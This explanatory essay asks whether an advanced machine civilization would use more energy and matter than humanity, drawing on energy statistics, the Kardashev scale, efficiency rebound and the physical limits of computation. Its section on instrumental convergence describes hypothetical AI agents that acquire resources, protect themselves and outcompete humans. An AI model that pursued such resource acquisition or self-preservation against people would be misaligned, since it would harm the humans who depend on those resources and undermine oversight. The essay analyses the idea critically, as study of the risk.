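# Would an advanced AI civilization use more matter and energy than humanity, and where would its needs meet ours?

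## The argument and the quantities it depends on

A machine civilization is a population of AI systems and machines that can maintain and extend itself without human labour. None exists. Some writers on the long-term future of AI hold that, if one arose, its need for materials and energy would set it against humanity, even if nobody had built it to be hostile. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

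1. Humans and machines both need matter and energy.
2. A more advanced civilization has a higher throughput, meaning that it processes more matter or energy per unit of time. A machine civilization more advanced than humanity would therefore process more than humanity does.
3. Some of what the machines need would be things that humans also need and that are in limited supply.
4. When two parties of very unequal power need the same limited things, conflict between them is likely.

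If all four are true, an advanced machine civilization and humanity are likely to come into conflict. Conflict here includes any case where one side decides how a resource is used and the other goes without something it needs because it is either overpowered or outbid.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI and become extinct or permanently powerless. The second expects the builders of such systems to keep control and dominate everyone else, in which case the machines never become a separate party with needs of their own. The third expects AI to take over much human work without ending human civilization. The resource argument matters mostly to people who take loss of control seriously, because it offers one explanation of how uncontrolled machines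 could harm people.

Premise 1 is hardly in doubt, since only a machine that ran without a power supply and never wore out would refute it. It is also a weak claim, because it is as true of a wristwatch as of a steelworks.

Premise 2 would be false if a civilization could grow more capable while its total throughput stayed level or fell. Evidence against the premise has to concern total throughput, because efficiency can improve while consumption rises. If computers come to need half the energy per calculation and their owners run four times as many calculations, energy consumption doubles.

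Premise 3 would fail if machines could get what they need from places or materials that humans do not use, or if they took too little from shared supplies for anyone to notice. Even a very large machine civilization would not compete with humans if it used only resources that nobody else wants.

Premise 4 is a claim about what usually happens, so one peaceful counterexample would not refute it. The evidence against it would be a pattern of unequal parties sharing a scarce resource for long periods, whether through trade, through law, or because the stronger one has little reason to take the rest.

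The argument needs all four premises to be true, so its conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If premise 1 is certain and each later premise has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

### Power, stocks, heat and rivalry

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 360,000 joules. If it runs for six minutes, the energy doubles and the power stays the same. Energy agencies usually report in exajoules a year (an exajoule, EJ, is a billion billion joules), while physicists prefer watts. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so one exajoule a year is a steady rate of about 32 billion watts.

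A stock is a fixed quantity that its users can exhaust, and a flow arrives at a fixed rate. A woodpile is a stock: burn it twice as fast and it lasts half as long. The sunlight that comes through the window is a flow, and nobody can use tomorrow's share today. The distinction matters because growth affects the two differently. If use starts at D a year and grows at a rate r, a stock of size R lasts for

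t = ln(1 + rR/D) / r

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a preprint from MIT's business school and the rocket company Blue Origin, apply this to deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in seawater that could one day fuel fusion reactors. They estimate the oceans' supply at 15.8 trillion EJ. At today's rate of energy use that would last about 25 billion years. If use grew by 3% a year it would last about 680. A flow never runs out, but demand that keeps growing overtakes it, and for a flow of S a year this happens after ln(S/D) / r years.

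Nearly all energy used ends up as heat, which engineers call waste heat. A laptop that draws 50 watts warms a room as much as a 50-watt heater, whatever it is computing. The think tank Ember says in a foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. These losses occur in places like engines and power stations, before the energy has done anything useful. Most of the remaining third turns into heat later, as when a car's motion warms its brakes or lamplight warms the walls. A planet can shed heat only by radiating it into space, so heat could limit industry on Earth even where fuel did not.

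A resource is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for another, as with a parking space but not a radio broadcast. Many of the resources in this argument are rival only in particular places. A solar panel in a field takes sunlight that crops could have used, but nobody at present uses the sunlight that misses the Earth. Matter and energy also differ in how long the rivalry lasts. The copper in a discarded machine can be recovered, though this takes energy, whereas energy that has become lukewarm heat is almost useless.

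### Baseline figures

Nachtrieb and Smith start from a human energy use of 633 EJ a year, which is a steady 20 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts). Other totals differ slightly depending on what they include. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025), whose tables are the source of the 633 EJ figure, gives a total supply of 654 EJ for 2024. Most of the difference is the wood and other traditional fuels that households burn. The Energy Institute puts the 2025 total above 600 EJ. These gaps of a few per cent are about as large as a few years' growth, since the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports a rise of 8 EJ in 2025. They are negligible compared with the ratios in the table below.

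| Quantity | Power | Compared with human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | about 20 W | one trillionth |
| All human brains together | about 0.16 TW | less than 1% |
| Human energy use | about 20 TW | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | about 174,000 TW | about 8,600 times |
| The Sun's whole output | about 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | about 19 trillion times |

In about an hour, the Earth receives as much energy from the Sun as humanity uses in a year, although it reflects about 30% of that light back into space. Only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. Any version of premise 3 that concerns energy must account for this, because a civilization that could work in space would have access to vastly more light than one that stayed on the ground.

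The power used by human brains bears on premise 2. Spread over 8.1 billion people, 20 TW comes to about 2,500 watts each. Robert Gray, who spent years searching for radio signals from other civilizations, estimated that a human body at rest runs on about 100 watts, and the brain accounts for about a fifth of that. Energy statistics leave out the brain's power, which comes from food. They count the fuel and electricity that people use to heat, move, light and manufacture things. This is more than a hundred times the power their brains use. Running a civilization can therefore take far more energy than the thinking done in it. A machine that used as little energy to think as a person does, or far less, could still belong to a civilization with a very large throughput, if that civilization built a great deal.

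The latest world total for material consumption is 115.1 billion tonnes in 2022, or 14.4 tonnes a person, a UN Environment Programme figure published in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). It covers crops and timber, fossil fuels, metals, and minerals such as sand and gravel, so coal and oil appear in both the energy and the material accounts. The UN Statistics Division's *Responsible consumption and production* defines a country's consumption as what it extracts plus its imports, minus its exports. Trade cancels out for the world as a whole, so the total should be close to what people take from the ground, fields and forests. The International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) gave a lower total, 106 billion tonnes. The difference between the two publications does not measure growth, but within the newer series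 consumption rose by 25% between 2015 and 2022.

Nobody has a comparable table for a machine civilization. Its throughput would depend on how many machines there were, what they did and how efficiently they did it. Physics sets upper limits on these quantities but doesn't determine their values.

### Kardashev and the meaning of "advanced"

The link between a civilization's advancement and its energy use goes back to the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. In a 1964 paper, he asked what kind of civilization could send information between the stars, and he ranked civilizations by whether they command roughly the power of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Nachtrieb and Smith describe Type I as the use of all the energy available on the home planet. But according to Gray, Kardashev meant the power that humanity already had in 1964, and the astronomer Carl Sagan later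 raised the threshold to 10¹⁶ watts, with Types II and III at 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts. Sagan's version allows fractional types, calculated as the base-ten logarithm of the power in megawatts, divided by ten, so each whole step is a ten-billion-fold increase in power. At 20 TW, humanity is at about Type 0.73.

Kardashev calculated that growth of only 1% a year would bring a civilization to Type II in 3,200 years. His arithmetic is correct, but he assumed steady growth. Nachtrieb and Smith make a similar assumption with a much higher rate. They estimate that AI's electricity demand has recently grown by 15% a year, and their simplest calculation applies that rate to the whole 633 EJ. Demand would then match the energy of all the sunlight reaching Earth after about 60 years. But by their own figure, AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. At 15% a year, its demand would take about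 40 years just to reach 633 EJ. Their computer simulation is the better guide to what their assumptions imply, because it treats AI and other demand separately. They also name several things that could slow the growth, including energy prices and more efficient hardware.

Using the Kardashev scale to support premise 2 has a more basic problem. If "advanced" means "commands more power", the premise is true by definition and provides no information about machines. To avoid this, "advanced" has to mean something else, such as able to solve a wider range of problems or make more kinds of things. Gray explains that energy is a practical measure because it can be quantified and has risen for centuries, whereas progress in art or government is hard to quantify. But Kardashev and Sagan both thought that the information a civilization possesses could serve as a measure too. Sagan's estimate for humanity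 in 1973 was 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ bits, and the more recent estimates that Gray cites begin at 10¹⁸. The methods behind these estimates surely differ. Even so, stored information rose a thousandfold or more while energy use rose less than fourfold over the past sixty years, so humanity advanced much more by the information measure than by the energy measure.

### Instrumental convergence

Kardashev's scale does not explain why a civilization would want more power. Some forty years later, writers on artificial agents offered a reason. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. One of his examples is a chess-playing robot. Its goal is harmless, but more computing power would help it play better,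 and that requires hardware and electricity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. These instrumental goals include acquiring resources, surviving and improving technology. For example, an AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to keep a city clean would both have a use for another power station.

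In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that an AI need not hate people to harm them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. Taken literally, the argument is weak, because human bodies contain relatively little material. At an average of 50 kilograms each, all living humans weigh about 0.4 billion tonnes, which is less than two days of humanity's current material consumption. The argument is much stronger when applied to the things that keep people alive, such as farmland and fresh water, which exist in large quantities and convenient locations.

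The thesis explains why an agent may want resources, but not how much it would use. More hardware helps the theorem-prover only as long as the gain exceeds the effort of getting it, and Omohundro's own list of drives includes using resources efficiently. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, would never have enough resources, but one that had to prove a single theorem might stop acquiring them early. Even a limited goal leaves some use for more resources, as Bostrom's defenders can reply, because the agent could check the proof again or guard against interruption. But each further check adds less, and at some point a small effort or risk outweighs the benefit.

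The thesis also leaves open whose resources an agent would take. An agent could mine ore under a city, which is nearby but has owners who will resist or demand payment, or ore in an asteroid, which has no owner on site but is hard to reach. Its choice depends on its technology and on how strong the owners are. Bostrom himself cautioned that convergent goals do not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict.

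A civilization consists of many agents. If most of them were content with little and a few had open-ended goals, the few could come to hold most of the resources because they kept expanding. This selection argument requires far less agreement among machines about what is worth wanting. The theorist Forrest Landry extends the argument by starting with selection among the machines' parts.

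## Industrial humanity: did progress mean using more?

Humanity is the only civilization whose energy use we have been able to track as it grew more advanced, so its history is the first test of premise 2. Its total use has risen enormously, which could be because each person uses more or because there are more people. The difference matters because machines would multiply differently from humans and have different goals.

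### Energy and materials from foraging to the present

In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson estimates that hunter-gatherers used about 200 watts each, twice what a resting body uses, and that early farmers used about 600. For later dates, Gray places humanity at Type 0.58 on the Kardashev scale in 1800 and Type 0.61 in 1900. Sagan's formula converts these to about 0.63 and 1.3 TW, give or take 12% because Gray rounds the types to two decimals. The table combines these figures with a rounded world total for 1970 and common population estimates, which are little better than guesses for the two earliest rows.

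| Period | Power per person | People | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers, 12,000 years ago | 200 W | 5 million | 0.001 TW |
| Farmers, 2,000 years ago | 600 W | 250 million | 0.15 TW |
| World in 1800 | 600 W | 1 billion | 0.6 TW |
| World in 1900 | 800 W | 1.6 billion | 1.3 TW |
| World in 1970 | 1,900 W | 3.7 billion | 7 TW |
| World now | 2,500 W | 8.1 billion | 20 TW |

The world's entire forager population used about as much power as one large power station delivers today. Since then, total use has grown about 20,000-fold. Use per person grew about twelvefold and population about 1,600-fold, so most of the increase came from population. The same is true of shorter periods. Since 1800, use per person has risen fourfold and population eightfold. Since 1970, use per person has risen by about a third, while population has more than doubled.

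World averages also hide how unevenly industry spread. In 1800, the world used no more energy per person than Chaisson's early farmers, because most people still farmed, but he estimates that industrial societies of that time used 1,600 watts per person.

Material use has grown faster than energy use in recent decades. The International Resource Panel puts extraction in 1970 at about 30 billion tonnes, or 8 tonnes per person. The latest UN total is nearly four times as large, and the amount per person has risen to 14.4 tonnes. The two totals come from slightly different series, but that difference is far too small to explain the increase. Sand, gravel and other building minerals make up the largest part of it. So far, the record agrees with premise 2. As humanity became more capable, it processed more energy and matter, both in total and per person.

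### Chaisson's energy rate density

Chaisson thinks this history belongs to a much older pattern. His measure, energy rate density, is the power flowing through a system divided by the system's mass, in watts per kilogram. The Sun gives out 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, which comes to 0.0002 W/kg. An adult who weighs 65 kilograms and eats 2,800 kilocalories a day comes to about 2 W/kg, ten thousand times as much. Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, gives these values:

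| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | about 0.1 to 1 |
| Animals | 0.5 to 10 |
| Human brain | about 20 |
| Human society | about 50 |
| Machines, from early engines to jet aircraft | 10 to 3,000 |

He claims that the figure rises with complexity, meaning the intricacy of a system's interacting parts, and that it has risen over the 14 billion years from the first galaxies to modern technology. He gathered the data in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014). He suggests that the rise comes from a kind of selection, in which systems that draw energy at a suitable rate survive and those that draw too little or too much do not.

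Simple things can also score very high. A 2,000-watt kettle that weighs a kilogram reaches 2,000 W/kg while it boils, a hundred times the figure for a brain. Chaisson allows for exceptions and rests his case on the general trend, but a high value does not prove that something is complex.

A worse problem is the mass he chooses for society. He gets 50 W/kg by dividing humanity's 19 TW by the weight of human bodies alone, although most of that power runs through engines, furnaces and buildings. When he rates a car or a computer, he divides by the weight of the machine. Elhacham and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Global Human-Made Mass Exceeds All Living Biomass* that everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing 20 TW by that mass gives roughly 0.02 W/kg, which would put industrial society below plants instead of near the top of his curve.

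Even a sound version of the curve could not establish premise 2, because power per kilogram does not determine total power use. Chaisson himself says that absolute energy is a poor guide to complexity, since a star is far more energetic than a flower. A civilization of a million tonnes of machines running at 3,000 W/kg, sixty times his figure for human society, would fit his trend. But it would contradict the premise, because it would draw only 3 TW, less than a sixth of what humanity uses.

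Among the computers he lists, power per kilogram rose more than fourfold while the power of a single machine fell by a factor of about 800. ENIAC, a room-sized machine of the 1940s, weighed 8.5 tons and drew 50,000 watts, or 6.4 W/kg by his reckoning. A MacBook of around 2014 weighed 2.2 kilograms and drew 60 watts, or 28 W/kg. But the number of machines also changed. A billion such laptops running at once would draw 60 billion watts, more than a million times what ENIAC drew.

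### Rich countries that use less

Energy use per person has fallen in several rich countries while their economies grew, contrary to Chaisson's expectation that it will go on rising for as long as human culture evolves. By the US government's energy accounts, Americans used nearly 12,000 watts each in the late 1970s and a little over 9,000 in 2023, while real output per person about doubled. Use per person fell more steeply in Britain, from about 5,000 watts in 2000 to a little over 3,000 in 2022 by the IEA's figures, while output per person grew by about a fifth. Economists call this decoupling, meaning that output grows while the use of a resource grows more slowly or falls.

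America's population grew by about half over the period, so its total energy use still rose by roughly 15%. Britain's total fell by more than a quarter, which makes it a counterexample to premise 2, since that premise is about total use. Part of the British fall came from replacing coal-fired power stations with wind farms. A coal station burns two or three units of energy for each unit of electricity it sells, and statisticians count all of the coal but only the electricity from a wind farm. Some of the recorded fall was therefore waste heat, and some was a real drop in consumption.

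A rich country can also lower its energy use by buying steel and electronics from abroad instead of making them. Hannah Ritchie (2021) of the website Our World in Data corrected for this in *A Number of Countries Have Decoupled Economic Growth from Energy Use* by adding the energy used to make each country's imports and subtracting the energy used to make its exports. Energy use still fell in several rich countries while output grew, so moving factories overseas doesn't explain the whole decline.

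The correction makes a much bigger difference for materials. *The Material Footprint of Nations* (Wiedmann et al., 2015) traced the ore, rock, fuel and crops behind the goods consumed in 186 countries, wherever those materials were extracted. When a country's output was 10% higher, its footprint was on average about 6% higher. Richer countries needed less material per dollar of output but more in total. The data end in 2008, and some countries may have done better since.

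The world as a whole can't lower its measured use of energy and materials by importing goods made elsewhere, and its use of both is still rising. Decoupling shows that a society can grow richer on less energy, at least for some decades and from a high starting point, but there is no comparable evidence for a whole civilization, which is what premise 2 is about. But much of the world is still building the houses, roads and power grids that rich countries finished long ago, and its demand could level off once these are built.

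### When efficiency raises consumption

Technology that needs less energy for each task can still increase total energy use. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that this had happened with steam engines. Engines that burned less coal for the same work made steam power cheaper, so more industries adopted it and Britain's coal consumption rose. Economists call the effect rebound when efficiency gains make people use more of something, and backfire or the Jevons paradox when the extra use exceeds the saving.

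Whether backfire happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose energy is the only cost of some service, such as light or transport. Doubling efficiency then halves the service's price. If a 1% fall in price raises the amount people want by roughly η%, energy use changes in proportion to

(efficiency)^(η − 1).

With η at 0.3, doubling efficiency cuts energy use by 38%, instead of the 50% it would save if nobody changed their habits. With η at 1, the saving disappears. With η at 1.5, energy use rises by 41%. In practice the effect is weaker because energy is only part of what people spend on a service. A driver also pays for the car and spends hours at the wheel, so halving the fuel bill does not halve the price of a journey.

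*The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, found that when heating, driving and similar household uses became more efficient in rich countries, extra use generally took back less than 30% of the saving. People whose houses are already warm, for example, have little reason to make them hotter. Chaisson warns that efficiency gains might backfire and calls fuel-efficient cars perhaps the best example, since people drive them more, but the measurements don't support him on cars.

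In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006), Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that between 1800 and 2000 the price of light in Britain fell to less than a three-thousandth of its starting level, while the amount each person used grew about 6,500-fold. Incomes also grew about fifteenfold, so price was not the only cause. Still, households that once made do with a candle or two found new uses for light, and whole industries now work through the night.

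Backfire is therefore most likely where energy is a large part of the cost and demand is far from satisfied. Computing may be such a case, as the growth of data centres suggests. Rebound explains why efficiency alone cannot guarantee lower total energy use, but it happens only if someone wants more of the service. If machines' demand for computation were fixed, every gain in efficiency would cut their energy use, down to the physical minimum.

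### Kardashev's forecast and ten futures for the Earth

Kardashev's projection of steady growth to the power output of a star assumed that wants would never run out. In 1964 he wrote that he saw "no reasons" why the growth of energy use should slow substantially. *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (2024) points out that he was writing during the exceptional boom that followed 1950. (A technosphere is all of a civilization's technology.) In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed energy use would grow 7% a year, in line with the data of his day, but the rate has since dropped to about 2%. At 7% a year from 1970, humanity would now be using about 290 TW instead of 20.

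The paper proposes reading Kardashev's types as upper limits on the starlight a civilization could collect within a given region, without implying that it ever will. Even a crowded and wealthy humanity would stay far below the first limit. The space-science website Centauri Dreams reports on a 2024 study by the NASA scientist Ravi Kopparapu and colleagues, which found that 30 billion people living at a high standard on solar power would need much less energy than the sunlight reaching their planet. At Chaisson's figure of 12,500 watts per person in developed countries, that population would use 375 TW, or about 0.2% of that sunlight.

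In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) tried to replace Kardashev's single trend line with a systematic set of alternatives for the next thousand years. They began with 16 combinations of economic, political and social systems and 360 combinations of technological traits, such as whether machines operate without humans and where in the solar system most technology is located. Pairing these gave 5,760 possible worlds. They discarded self-contradictory worlds and merged similar ones until ten were left. They used the language model Claude to draft descriptions and arguments, which they checked and often corrected. For each remaining world, they then worked out a history, a population for every settled planet and how people met their needs.

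| Scenario | Condition after 1,000 years | Power | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | stable after a collapse | 1 TW | 0.05 times |
| Restoration | stable after a collapse | 10 TW | 0.5 times |
| Golden Age | stable | 25 TW | 1.3 times |
| Out of Eden | stable | 60 TW | 3 times |
| Ouroboros | alternating growth and collapse | 60 TW before a collapse | 3 times |
| Big Brother is Watching | growing 0.12% a year | 60 TW | 3 times |
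| Transhumanism | stable | 100 TW | 5 times |
| Wild West | growing 0.26% a year | 250 TW | 13 times |
| Sword of Damocles | growing 0.35% a year | 600 TW | 33 times |
| Deus Ex Machina | growing 0.98% a year | 320,000 TW | 17,000 times |

Four of the ten worlds are still growing, and only Deus Ex Machina grows at close to the 1% a year that Kardashev assumed. It is also the one in which a civilization of sentient AI leaves the Earth and builds across the solar system. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that rapid growth is possible but not inherent to human futures. They warn that the scenarios are not forecasts and that their number does not indicate probability, so the result does not mean that rapid growth has a one-in-ten chance.

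The energy figures do not come from any analysis of machines, so they are not good evidence that machines would use far more than people do. In every scenario the researchers multiplied the population by 75 billion joules a year, about 2,400 watts each, which is enough for a good human life today. They assumed that better efficiency and new demands would cancel out. The power figures are therefore proportional to population, and Deus Ex Machina has the highest because it has 200 trillion inhabitants, each with a human's energy allowance. The same scenario includes a Dyson swarm that captures a large fraction of the Sun's light, yet its calculated 320,000 TW is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The AI civilization uses 17,000 times as much energy as humanity according to the population calculation, or trillions of times as much if it has the swarm.

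The study is better evidence against endless growth than against premise 2. The premise only requires a more advanced civilization to use more than humanity does now, and a civilization can do that and then stop growing. Total use ends up higher than today's in eight of the ten worlds, if Ouroboros is counted at its peak. The other two lost much of their advanced technology. But a fixed allowance per person makes this result almost automatic, because only a smaller population can then lower the total. The researchers also assumed that humans survive in every scenario and that technology grows out of human needs, so none of their 5,760 worlds includes a machine civilization with no interest in those needs.

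### From people to machines

Human demand has slowed largely for reasons specific to humans. People in most countries are having fewer children, and Centauri Dreams cites a UN projection that the world's population will peak at a little over 10 billion this century. Comfort also has limits, since a person can sit in only one heated room at a time. Neither limit need apply to machines. A factory can build more machines as fast as its supplies allow, and a machine with an open-ended task could always use more computation.

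Human demand for energy rose for reasons that may not apply to machines. People burn fuel to keep warm, travel and cook, and they buy large cars partly to impress the neighbours. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* raises the possibility that AI could become efficient so quickly that a civilization develops without an ever-growing energy supply, though it offers no calculation. The 2,500 watts that an average person uses are therefore no guide to what a machine would use, and the number of machines matters at least as much. At a laptop's 60 watts each, about 330 billion machines would match humanity's 20 TW, or some 40 for every person alive. That leaves out the mines and factories needed to build and replace them, which could well use more energy than running the machines.

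Farmers replaced foragers across most of the world, although foragers used a third as much energy per head and in many places ate better. Farming fed far more people from the same land, and the larger communities pushed the smaller ones aside regardless of what anyone wanted. The selection argument about machines with open-ended goals describes the same process, in which groups that expand come to outnumber frugal ones. This would not happen under a single designer or government that could limit their numbers.

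## A computer near the physical limits: could advanced machines need little?

Computers are far more efficient than they were in the 1940s, and physics allows them to improve much further. A machine civilization could in principle use a small fraction of humanity's energy and still solve more problems than humanity does, which would make premise 2 false. The lower limit on that fraction depends on the minimum energy a computation requires.

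### The Landauer limit

A computer stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, in something physical that has two possible states. Imagine a box with a partition across the middle and a single gas molecule inside. A molecule in the left half stands for 0, and one in the right half stands for 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 without knowing what it was. One way is to pull out the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half of the box remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing it takes work. The pressure is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero and V is the volume. The work is

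W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

with the integral running from half the box's volume to the whole. The molecule is no faster afterwards, because the box stays at the temperature of its surroundings, so all the work leaves as heat.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that any device that erases an unknown bit at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd (2000) explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, their entropy (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements they could be in) rises by at least k ln 2. Multiplying that increase by T gives the minimum heat.

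The Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased at 300 K, roughly room temperature. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, it is a hundred times lower. But cooling a computer on Earth to 3 K would save no energy, because a refrigerator would have to pump the heat back up to 300 K. Even an ideal refrigerator uses 99 joules of work for every joule it removes, which brings the total back to the room-temperature figure. A computer in deep space could radiate its heat directly into space. However, a surface at 3 K emits only a hundred-millionth as much heat per square metre as one at 300 K, so the computer would need at least a million times the radiator area to erase bits at the same rate.

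### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can compute without erasing any. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output. An AND operation gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The other three pairs of inputs all give 0, so an output of 0 loses the information about which pair went in. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss by having three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and the gate can still run backwards.

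In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that any computation can run reversibly. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation in reverse, which returns its working memory to the starting state without erasing anything. Cells may already do something similar. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) says they appear to copy DNA into RNA through chemical reactions that are reversible in practice.

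Reversible computing still has drawbacks, including lower speed. An ordinary chip charges a wire by connecting it abruptly to the power supply, which wastes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually. If the rise takes a time t and the circuit has resistance R, it wastes 2RC/t times as much energy as the ordinary chip, according to *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026). Making t 200 times as long as RC cuts the loss to 1% of the ordinary chip's.

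Slower circuits do less work per second, so their owner needs more of them. Suppose N circuits together perform F operations a second, and each operation loses an energy a/t. Each circuit can then take t = N/F seconds over an operation, and the total power is

P = aF²/N.

Twice as many circuits can do the same work on half the power. This saves energy but uses more matter, and premise 2 is about both.

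Correcting errors also takes energy. Heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and a computer that corrects the flip must eventually erase the record of the error. The more slowly the computer runs, the more errors build up during each operation. If an operation lasting time t takes energy a/t to run and bt to correct its errors, the total is lowest at t = √(a/b), where it is 2√(ab). Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that this trade-off gives a reversible computer a best speed, below which slowing down no longer saves energy.

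A computer that never erases also needs memory to store its intermediate results until it can undo them. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, analysed a long computation as a chain of saved states. With room for S saved states, a computer can complete at most 2^(S−1) steps if it never erases and leaves only the answer behind, so eight saved states allow 128 steps. Room for one more doubles the number of steps but nearly triples the number of operations. They proved that a very long computation at a fixed speed uses the least energy when the computer works reversibly for a stretch, erases one saved state and repeats. When an erasure uses five times as much energy as a reversible step, a computer that erases as little as possible can use more energy than one that erases everything.

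Engineers have so far achieved only modest energy savings with real chips. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have built adiabatic test chips. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River, which combines reversible logic with a power supply that recycles energy. It used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, says they trade speed for energy at roughly one for one and recommends the circuits for repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy.

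### Lloyd's limit on speed

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can run. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ

operations a second. Lloyd applied this to an imaginary laptop that weighs one kilogram and puts all the energy in its mass (E = mc²) to work. It could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. E is the energy that the computer contains, which it need not use up, so the formula gives a top speed and says nothing about fuel consumption.

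Lloyd calculates that even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, such a laptop would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to get rid of the errors, roughly the whole output of the Sun. Its contents would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atom would be more manageable, and he estimates that it could reach about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. By Landauer's formula, at room temperature that kilogram would still give off about 3 billion watts with the same error rate, but only 0.3 watts with one error in 10²⁰ operations. The energy needs of a very advanced computer may thus depend mainly on how reliable its parts are.

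Lloyd's limit is proportional to energy, so two kilograms of matter can do twice as much computing as one. A civilization that had perfected its computers would still gain computing power from each additional kilogram.

### Energy per operation in 2025 and 2026

AI chips mostly perform floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers that have fractional parts. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule at 16-bit precision, or about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Meta's MTIA chip needed about 0.5 picojoules, and Nvidia's own ratings for the B200, a leading chip of 2025, come to about 0.44. These figures are for chips running at full speed, and chips in daily use need more energy per operation.

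At the 40% a year in the title, efficiency doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly that rate in 2026. If the best chips have kept to it since 2024, they now use about a quarter of a picojoule. Progress used to be faster. Thumann and Soloveichik cite a finding that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every year and a half for more than six decades. Ice River's 30% saving is about equal to one ordinary year of improvement in AI chips.

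A floating-point operation erases many bits because the circuit discards intermediate results. If it erases 1,000, which is only a round guess, the Landauer limit for one operation at room temperature is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 uses about 250,000 times that. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, closing the gap would take about 37 years, and nobody knows whether the trend can last that long.

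The amount of computing is growing faster than its efficiency. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If those chips also became 40% more efficient each year, the power needed to run each new batch still grew by about 80% a year. Better software also gets more out of the same hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These efficiency gains have not reduced total power use, as one would expect where rebound is strong.

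### Running eight billion artificial brains

Suppose that a computer needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to do what a human brain does. At the H100's efficiency, that takes about 700 watts. Eight billion such computers, one for nearly every person alive, would need 5.6 TW, or more than a quarter of humanity's energy use. At the Landauer limit, with 1,000 erasures per operation, they would need

8 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 23 million joules a second,

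or 23 megawatts (MW, a million watts). At today's world average, a town of about 9,000 people uses that much.

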